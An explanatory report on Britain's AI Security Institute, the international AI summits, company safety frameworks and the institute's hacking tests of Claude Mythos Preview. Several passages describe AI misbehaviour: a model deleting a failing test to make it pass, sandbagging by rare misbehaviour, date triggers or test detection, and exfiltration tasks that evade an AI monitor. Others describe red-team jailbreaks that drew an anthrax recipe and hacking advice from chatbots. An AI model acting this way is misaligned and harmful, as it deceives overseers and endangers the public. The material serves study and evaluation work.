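# Britain's role in AI safety and alignment research since the Bletchley Park summit

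## Bletchley Park and the institute Britain built

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house north of London where Alan Turing and others broke German codes in the Second World War. It was the first international summit on the dangers of the most advanced AI. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute there, a government research body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and studies how to keep them under control. No state had set up anything like it before. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and both names are abbreviated as AISI. By the middle of 2026 it employed about 200 people and had tested more than 30 models, some before their public release. It has no legal power to demand a model from anyone. Much of Britain's work on AI safety since 2023, and much of the argument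 over that work, has involved the institute.

### Basic terms

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. General-purpose means that the same model can draft a letter, write software and answer a question about virology. GPT-4, the best model available to ChatGPT's paying users in 2023, counted as frontier AI when the delegates met at Bletchley but would fall well short today.

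Much of the worry about such models concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Suppose a programmer asks a model to make a failing software test pass. The model can fix the fault or delete the test. Either way the error message disappears, and a programmer who looks no further will not know which happened. The minister for AI, Narayan (2026), said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that models may behave in ways nobody intended or foresaw, and that many experts take seriously the possibility that people could lose control of advanced systems as a result.

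The stakes are higher with agents, which are models connected to tools and left to work through many steps on their own. A chatbot asked for a cheap flight suggests some websites, while an agent with a browser and a payment card compares the fares and buys the ticket. An agent can also search a company's network for a weakness and break in through it.

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Some evaluations measure what a model can do. For example, researchers might ask the model and working biologists the same hundred questions about failed laboratory procedures and compare their scores. Other evaluations measure what a model tends to do, such as how often it deletes a failing software test when the bug is hard to fix.

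Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train models to refuse, and add filters to catch what the training misses. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times report from May 2026, describes a case in which safeguards failed. Four of AISI's experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it declined. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated variations on the request, until it produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. AISI's red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weak points, also got through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking advice.

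The red team passes such results to the developer, who tries to fix the problem and reports back. This is most useful before a model is released, which is why outside bodies do pre-deployment testing. In November and December 2024, for instance, AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

### From taskforce to summit

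AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, for which the government announced £100 million in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model. In May, Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalled them telling him that the pace of development surprised even them, and the meeting seems to have turned his attention towards safety. The Star traces the institute to this meeting, but the government had already announced the taskforce. In June, Sunak made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, the taskforce's chair, and by September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce.

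Hogarth's team hired quickly and published reports on its progress. According to the AI Security Institute's own chronology, in its first eleven weeks the team set up an advisory board that included the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge, and formed four research partnerships. By 30 October, two days before the summit opened, the taskforce had tripled its research capacity, added six partnerships and hired senior people from OpenAI and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public testing of AI systems.

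About 150 people attended, among them the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission and António Guterres for the United Nations. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, despite protests from some of Sunak's party, including the former prime minister Liz Truss. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Elon Musk represented the industry, and academics and a few civil society groups also attended.

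On the first day of the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration. They wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or unintended failures of control, and they singled out risks in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They assigned developers of frontier AI a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including testing. They also committed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies based on it, and meet again.

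The declaration was not binding, so each country remained free to regulate AI as it liked, or not at all. The signatories set no threshold above which a model would be too dangerous to release, and they created no regulator, penalty or timetable. This is probably why both the United States and China could sign. Getting both signatures on a text that used the word "catastrophic" was the summit's main diplomatic result.

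On the second day, a smaller group that did not include China agreed that governments should share in testing the next generation of models, both before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. The group included the governments of Britain, the United States, France, Germany, Japan and Singapore, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Until then developers had largely tested their own products, and Sunak intended the agreement to change that. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," he told the New York Times in 2026. The participants did not settle which models a government would see, how long before release it would see them, or how much its testers would learn about a model's inner workings. They also did not settle what would happen if a government found something alarming and the company still wanted to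 release the model.

### The objection to the summit's agenda

On 30 October 2023, before the summit opened, more than a hundred organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter coordinated by the Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. They called the summit a missed opportunity because its agenda dwelt on possible future disasters, while employers were already using algorithms to dismiss workers and police forces were already using them to profile people. They also objected that a handful of large companies had seats while the workers and communities already affected by AI mostly did not. Harris made a related point in London on the summit's first day, arguing that losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm is existential for an elderly patient.

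The government had answered part of this in advance, in papers setting out the summit's scope. It wrote that the focus on frontier AI was not meant to play down bias, misinformation or job losses, and that other international forums and domestic processes were better places to deal with those. Officials replied that the guest list included governments, academia and civil society as well as industry.

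The charge of speculation now looks weak. Within three years a government red team could get an anthrax recipe from a chatbot, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, pointed to headlines about AI agents hacking governments and terrorists trying to turn language models into weapons. The complaint about large companies is stronger, because AISI's best-known work depends on models that a few firms choose to share. Few people understood frontier models in 2023, and most of them had ties to the companies. Hogarth had been an early backer of Anthropic, though he sold his stake after joining the government, at some cost to himself. Dismissal by algorithm and biased policing never became the institute's main focus. When the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), explained the change of name to a parliamentary committee in *Letter AI Security Institute*,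 he defined the institute's focus as serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

### Why Britain took this role

Britain has few frontier developers of its own. Google DeepMind, the most important laboratory in London, belongs to an American company, and nearly all the other firms that signed up to testing at Bletchley were American too. The British government therefore could not gain a say over frontier AI in the ordinary way, by regulating companies at home, but it could offer technical expertise. In 2023 hardly any government employed people able to examine a frontier model. Britain had strong universities, DeepMind's researchers and an intelligence service, GCHQ, with long experience of technical security work. If the state hired some of those people and tested models well, companies would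 have a reason to cooperate with it and other governments would be more likely to listen.

Britain may also have benefited from not being one of the two AI superpowers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI is well placed to be an honest broker, especially on highly technical questions, because it has talented staff and neither Washington nor Beijing created it. They also point to a commercial motive. An industry of firms and think tanks that check AI systems has grown up around the institute and the summit. It provides 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the British economy, and the government has calculated that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. The 2030 figure assumes "the right interventions" and is better read as an ambition.

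Britain's strategy of acting as an honest broker works only if both sides want one. A country without developers has little to bargain with if the developers, or their own government, stop cooperating. The White House showed this in September 2026 when it asked American companies to hold new models back from British testers.

### Money, computers and people

The government has backed AISI with £360 million (about $480 million), according to The Star. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was to receive about $10 million in 2026. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the British figure appears to cover several years and the American figure covers only one, but the gap is still wide. AISI distributes part of its money as research grants.

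There is less public information about the institute's computing resources, which it describes as substantial without giving a figure. The taskforce had helped to establish Isambard-AI, which was to be the country's fastest supercomputer. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) launched it at the University of Bristol in July 2025.

Published figures for the institute's staff conflict. The Star reported roughly 100 employees in May 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from June, gives about 200, of whom more than 100 are technical staff. The newspaper probably counted only technical staff. The institute has grown quickly from just over 30 technical staff in May 2024. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* describes a former institute strategist's two years there, during which it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds.

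To hire at that speed, the institute needed an exemption from normal civil service rules. Civil servants are normally recruited through fair and open competition, which takes months, while AI companies are used to taking someone from application to first day in about a week. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains the arrangement that the Commission and AISI worked out from 2024. A 2010 law lets the Commission, which regulates fairness in recruitment, exempt appointments from open competition where the needs of the service justify it. The Commission usually grants such exemptions sparingly. For AISI it piloted "class approvals", which cover a whole type of role at once, provided that candidates go through several technical and behavioural interviews and that the institute reports on how it uses the power.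 The Commission was satisfied enough to enlarge the allowance and then extend the method to other organisations.

Pay is the harder problem. In its 2026 job advertisements, the AI Security Institute said most offers for research posts would fall between £65,000 and £145,000, plus an employer's pension contribution of nearly 29 per cent. That is generous for the civil service but a small fraction of what the same people could earn elsewhere. Many staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars to do what some of them call a tour of duty. The phrase suggests that they do not plan to stay permanently, which is a reasonable worry for an institute that depends on their expertise.

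The same advertisements show roughly how the researchers divide the work. A Chem Bio team, which includes virologists and bacteriologists as well as programmers, studies whether models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Its engineering posts are open only to British nationals who can pass security vetting. The Human Influence team runs experiments on persuasion, manipulation and emotional attachment to chatbots. The Model Transparency team studies whether evaluations can still be trusted once models can recognise a test or hide their reasoning. A Control Red Team attacks the systems that AI companies build to contain a model that may not be aligned. Other staff work on hacking and on safeguards.

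AISI's work goes well beyond testing single models. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists a study of AI persuasion in the journal Science with more than 76,000 participants, and work with Anthropic on how a tiny amount of corrupted training data can plant a hidden fault in a model. AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which other national institutes and independent testers now use. Beaumont was AISI's director at the time and was writing to celebrate its year, so his praise needs discounting, but anyone can check Inspect and the Science paper.

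### A directorate without a statute

AISI is a directorate, a division inside a government department. Parliament passed no act to create it and has given it no powers, so it cannot require a company to submit a model, delay a release or fix a fault. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would take legislation. AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train the leading models. Outsiders also complain that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. Secrecy is defensible for dangerous information such as a recipe for anthrax, but it also means that the public has to take much of the institute's value on trust.

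AISI has no statutory basis, which made it easy to move. In July 2026 Andy Burnham, who had just succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, abolished DSIT, the department that had housed it. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AISI passed to the Cabinet Office, whose core functions Burnham was merging with those of 10 Downing Street in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly reported that a minister had told the House of Lords AISI would sit in the new office. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reports that a letter from three cabinet ministers confirmed this in September. At the end of November, AISI's website still described it as part of DSIT.

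It is not yet clear whether the move strengthens AISI. It brings the institute closer to the prime minister and to a new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, unrelated to the 2023 taskforce, that is to drive the government's overall strategy. But other departments now handle the rest of AI policy. The business department took over AI investment and infrastructure. Cyber security, the field of some of AISI's most prominent tests, went to the department that also covers sport and culture. Narayan now attends Cabinet and serves in both the prime minister's office and the business department. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, doubted how much of this the AI minister would oversee day to day, and feared that Burnham had spread AI policy too thinly for anyone to grasp it.

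### Leadership

Hogarth has stayed on as chair. The first director was Oliver Ilott, a civil servant. In the autumn of 2025 he was promoted within DSIT, and Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, took over as interim director. Transformer, in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, interpreted the appointment as cementing the focus on national security. Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI, became chief technology officer in 2024 and also the prime minister's adviser on AI in August 2025.

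In June 2026 the institute advertised for two equal co-leaders. The director would run policy, national security and operations for between £100,000 and £162,500 a year. The scientific co-leader, described in the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* listing, would need a significant body of research on frontier AI and would earn at least £230,000. The higher salary probably reflects the market for researchers.

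Henry de Zoete became director in August, and Beaumont returned to GCHQ. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported at the same time that Nate Burnikell would be chief strategy officer. Leung gave up her two full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her new roles as vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce. By 30 November Burnikell had also become a director, the title he and de Zoete used in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

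Both men were involved from the start. Burnikell was head of safety in the Foundation Model Taskforce and later ran AISI's research unit, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. De Zoete, a former ministerial adviser and technology company founder, advised Sunak on AI. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* credits him with leading Britain's approach to the Bletchley summit and the creation of the institute. He was later one of Britain's two lead negotiators for the next summit, in Seoul.

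## The summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Governments have held three summits since Bletchley, in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The summits' names suggest that the focus moved away from safety. Bletchley was the AI Safety Summit, Paris the AI Action Summit and New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, refused to sign the main statement in Paris, and was one of dozens of signatories in New Delhi.

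### What the companies promised in Seoul

South Korea and Britain held the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, mostly by video. The themes were safety, innovation and inclusivity, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), so the agenda was already wider than at Bletchley. The main product was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of promises by companies. The 16 original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) joined later. Three of the 20 are Chinese, which is unusual for such an agreement.

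Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI policy documents (2024), each company agreed to assess its models for severe risks before release and, where appropriate, during training. It would set thresholds for the levels of risk it would regard as intolerable unless it could reduce them. It would also explain how it would keep its models below these thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. If no measure was enough, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It agreed to publish all this as a safety framework before the Paris summit.

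Anthropic's framework, for example, sets one threshold at the point where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. When a model reaches that point, Anthropic has to protect it better against theft and misuse. Under the Seoul text, if Anthropic could not reduce the risk enough, it would have to withhold the model.

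The companies chose their own thresholds, with advice from their home governments only "as appropriate". They could change their approach as the science developed, provided they publicly explained why, and they could withhold commercially sensitive details. The text gave nobody the power to check a framework or punish a company for ignoring it.

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four big developers that had agreed to pre-deployment testing at Bletchley had yet to give AISI access. The magazine asked the government whether voluntary promises were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. Officials replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

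According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. They would decide together which capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, would make a model's risks severe. China did not join them, although it had signed at Bletchley. The summit statements in Paris and New Delhi set no such threshold, so companies have continued to set their own.

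### How well the companies have kept their word

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Six companies had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung are harder to classify because IBM summarised its existing governance practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. This is probably why some assessments count six defaulters, while *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight, including all three Chinese signatories.

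The Seoul deadline probably pushed some companies to act. More than half of the frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). But the first came out in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, and the companies already leading on safety might well have published theirs anyway.

A company's published framework may still leave out much of what the company promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the contents of the twelve frameworks. The three elements that matter most for the Seoul pledge are thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting a release, and conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also gives each framework an overall score. The table combines the two assessments.

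| Company | Score (Stelling and colleagues) | Capability thresholds (METR) | Would halt release (METR) | Would halt development (METR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | Yes | No |
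| xAI | 16% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | No | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No | No |

So at the end of 2025 only six of the 20 signatories had a framework with all three elements.

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria included whether a company states the most harm it will accept and whether anyone independent audits its decisions. The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low marks. The most common weakness was vague wording. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, and often did not make clear who would decide.

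The exact figures are only a rough guide, because the researchers scored documents rather than conduct, so a careful company that publishes little does badly. The researchers also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Conduct can also be worse than the documents. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report it had promised, and later dropped specific capability thresholds from its draft framework. Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking.

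The record got worse in 2026. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI and Mistral, which had both signed the Seoul pledge, failed, as did DeepSeek, which never signed. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not published a framework.

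The panel's most important finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. In version 3 of its framework, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors were doing. OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival behaved less carefully. All four are among the six companies in the table with every element in place. The panel did not grade the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

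The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI as well as assessing it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, saying the companies "are sprinting toward a cliff". One panellist, David Krueger, was a founding research director at AISI. Readers may therefore want to give the letter grades less weight. The finding on pauses is more reliable because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of the frameworks.

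It is debatable whether these changes broke the Seoul pledge. A company could point to the clause that lets its approach evolve. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model with unacceptable risks contains no exception for what rivals do, and a pause that depends on rivals is hard to reconcile with that promise. The companies do face a real problem, because if one careful developer stops and the others continue, a less careful one may release the same dangerous model a few months later. Anthropic and OpenAI now say they would favour a slowdown if the leading companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on verifiable terms. That would almost certainly require an agreement between governments, and by 2025 the summits were moving away from such questions.

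### Paris, February 2025

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France and the European Union were increasing their investment in AI, and Macron wanted to talk about opportunity as well as risk. Sixty countries, including China and India, signed a final statement in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. The statement's aims covered safety, wider access to AI and the technology's effect on the environment.

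Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, he wanted governments to put growth ahead of safety. The United States gave no formal reason for refusing, but the speech made clear its opposition to heavy regulation.

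Britain gave almost the opposite reason for not signing, in effect that the statement was too weak. A government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" in it, and too little on the harder questions AI raises for national security. Downing Street denied following Washington. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said, as reported in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. Britain signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cyber security. Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), gave a member of the House of Lords the same explanation in nearly the same words.

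Few outsiders found this convincing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said it was hard to find anything in the statement that the government would disagree with. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact thought Britain was risking its "hard-won credibility" as a leader on safe AI. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. That was not the government's reason, though people understandably suspected it was.

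Britain's explanation for not signing the Paris text has some merit. In Seoul, Britain had persuaded companies to make fairly specific promises about severe risks, and governments to start work on shared thresholds. The Paris text did not advance either effort. A government that cared about this might reasonably have been disappointed, though it could also have signed the text and stated its disappointment.

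### From "Safety" to "Security"

On 14 February, three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced AISI's name change at the Munich Security Conference. Many people linked the two decisions because of the timing. DSIT (2025) called the change a "reset", while Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Hogarth, the institute's chair, went further and said it had focused on security from the start.

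In his letter to the parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other programmes in his department. A new criminal misuse team would do research with the Home Office, and the institute would take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether closed or openly released. He ended with an older safety concern, that risks might come from "the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them.

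Critics' complaints differed. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Birtwistle was among several experts who objected to the loss of work on bias. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* used the heading "AI Safety Is Dead, Long Live AI Security" and reported that the institute would now concentrate on cyber threats.

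Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more worried about military use. She pointed to AISI's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. She argued that frontier models are vulnerable to hackers and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive training data from them, so a state that uses them for defence could make itself less secure. She feared that superficial testing in the name of security would lead to the models being judged safe too early, and wanted evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships".

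AISI published *Our Research Agenda* on 6 May 2025, less than three months after becoming the AI Security Institute. The agenda is a good test of the charge that safety was dead. Cyber misuse is one of its six risk areas. The others are dual-use science (chiefly chemistry and biology), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience.

The work on autonomous systems is safety research that examines whether models could escape human control and whether they would be likely to try. The institute had built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out another model's weights (the numbers learned in training that define the model) while doing a legitimate job, without alerting an AI monitor.

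The researchers also planned to study sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability or a bad tendency from testers. They described three ways a model might do this: it could misbehave so rarely that a limited number of test runs would miss it, behave well until the date suggested that pre-release testing was over, or detect a test and deliberately do badly. The proposed countermeasures included checking the model's written reasoning for signs that it has detected the test, and looking for traces of deception in its internal activity.

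A day later the institute's alignment researchers set out their own plans in *UK AISI’s Alignment Team*. They wrote that no known technical measure would be reliable beyond artificial general intelligence, roughly the point at which AI matches people across most kinds of mental work. They proposed to sketch safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They would use the gaps in each sketch to identify problems for researchers in established fields such as theoretical computer science.

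Britain did not abandon safety, at least if safety means preventing catastrophe and loss of control. In 2026 the institute still listed alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas, although an agenda is only a plan. In 2025 it had added a little of what the critics of Bletchley had asked for, with a new subject called societal resilience that covers threats to jobs and people's overreliance on AI. It dropped bias as a subject, as ministers had said it would.

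The agenda does much less to answer Khlaaf. In it, AISI calls itself an "independent technical partner to labs", though it relies on those labs for access to their models. AISI also left out the details of its work on dual-use science.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series to be held in a developing country, and by far the most commercial. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that the Indian government expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. The conglomerate Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani $100 billion for data centres by 2035. Some policymakers told Nolan that the summit felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

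Eighty-six countries and two international organisations adopted the New Delhi Declaration, and a later count puts the total at 91. The declaration sets out broad aims under seven headings, including wider access to AI, trustworthy systems and economic growth. It is not binding, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. In his speech, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI and encouraged other countries to build on American technology.

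Leading AI companies also made new promises. They agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their models, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity, and to test the models better in languages and cultures they had neglected. Both promises are useful, especially for people who do not speak English, but unlike the Seoul commitments, neither addresses when a company should stop developing or deploying a model. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said delegates had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome.

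Britain's main contribution was to alignment research. During the summit, the AI Security Institute (2026) announced its first 60 alignment grants and new funders, which brought total funding to £27 million. Britain also signed the declaration (Bhavsar, 2026, *AI Impact Summit 2026*).

Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi makes its official explanation for refusing in Paris harder to accept. The New Delhi text was open to the same two objections, that it was vague about global governance and had little to offer on national security. The obvious difference is that the United States also signed this time. This does not prove that Britain followed Washington in 2025, since the government may simply have decided that a second refusal was not worth the trouble.

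### What came of the series

The early summits left behind a scientific report on AI risks, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, and a network of national institutes, founded after Seoul. Their most tangible effect on companies has been the spread of safety frameworks. In 2023, these were a voluntary experiment by a few developers. As a result of the Seoul summit, 20 companies on three continents promised to produce one by a fixed date, and most did.

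Lawmakers elsewhere have since given frameworks some legal force. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. Mistral has signed the code, despite never publishing the framework it promised in Seoul. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. The Seoul summit helped make it normal to ask developers for a framework, though it was not solely responsible for these laws.

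The laws also make the wording of the frameworks more important. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation in California. It will be difficult to fine a company for not pausing if it promised only to consider a pause.

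## Testing Claude Mythos Preview for hacking ability

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to everyone. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar tool. Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating, and few of them could try the model. AISI had already tested it, and published the results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The tests are typical of how the institute measures a model's abilities.

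### Access, tasks and scoring

A test begins when the developer gives AISI access to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model that may still change. The researchers send it instructions over an online connection and don't have a copy of the model. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), this access sometimes comes before public release, and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. For hacking tests, AISI can switch off the developers' filters. If the filters were on, a failure might only mean that they had blocked the model. The scores therefore measure the model's underlying ability, which is usually more than an ordinary customer could get out of it.

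Most of the tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. The researchers hide a short string of characters, the flag, in a small computer system that has a security weakness. The model has to find the weakness and use it to retrieve the flag. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, give the number of these tasks as 71. The institute sorts them into four levels according to the experience a person would need:

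- technical non-expert: someone with technical skills, such as a data analyst, but little or no knowledge of security
- apprentice: one to three years of professional experience
- practitioner: three to ten years
- expert: at least ten years

A model either submits the right flag or does not, so a computer can do the marking.

Real attackers have to combine many skills that the challenges test separately, so AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One of them, called The Last Ones, imitates the network of a small company. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and a goal, and then works without human help. Its score is the number of steps it completes.

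AISI also limits how much computing a model may use on each attempt, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In the Mythos tests, the limit was 2.5 million tokens for challenges at the two lower levels, 50 million for practitioner and expert challenges, and 100 million for the ranges. Models cannot process that much text at once, so the software replaces older parts of the record with a summary that the model writes. Because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, AISI gave Mythos Preview five attempts at each challenge and ten at The Last Ones.

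### Inspect

AISI runs many of these tests with the free software Inspect. According to AISI's documentation, *Inspect*, every evaluation has three parts. A dataset holds the tasks and their correct answers. A solver produces the model's answer, which may take a single reply or hours of work by an agent. A scorer compares that answer with the correct one.

The documentation includes a simple capture-the-flag evaluation. The dataset is a file of challenges and their flags. The solver is an agent that reasons about what to do, runs a command, reads the result and repeats until it submits an answer. It may submit up to three answers. The scorer checks whether the flag appears in the answer. The agent's commands all run in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep untrusted code away from other systems. The researcher can cap messages, tokens, time or cost, and can read a full log afterwards.

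AISI made Inspect public in May 2024. By June 2026, more than 240 people had contributed to it, and a companion collection offered over 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own software. METR, the non-profit that tracks the Seoul frameworks, built its testing platform on Inspect. Shared software makes results easier to compare and saves each new institute from having to write its own.

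Outsiders cannot repeat the Mythos test because AISI keeps its hacking tasks private. It has good reason to, since published tasks could help attackers or end up in the training data of future models. But AISI also released many of its scores only as charts, so the research group Epoch AI had to read the values off the graphs to use them.

### What Mythos Preview and its successors achieved

Mythos Preview solved expert-level challenges in 73% of its attempts. No model had solved any of them before April 2025. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones. It finished in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

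Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network before reaching the specialised part, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking operational technology.

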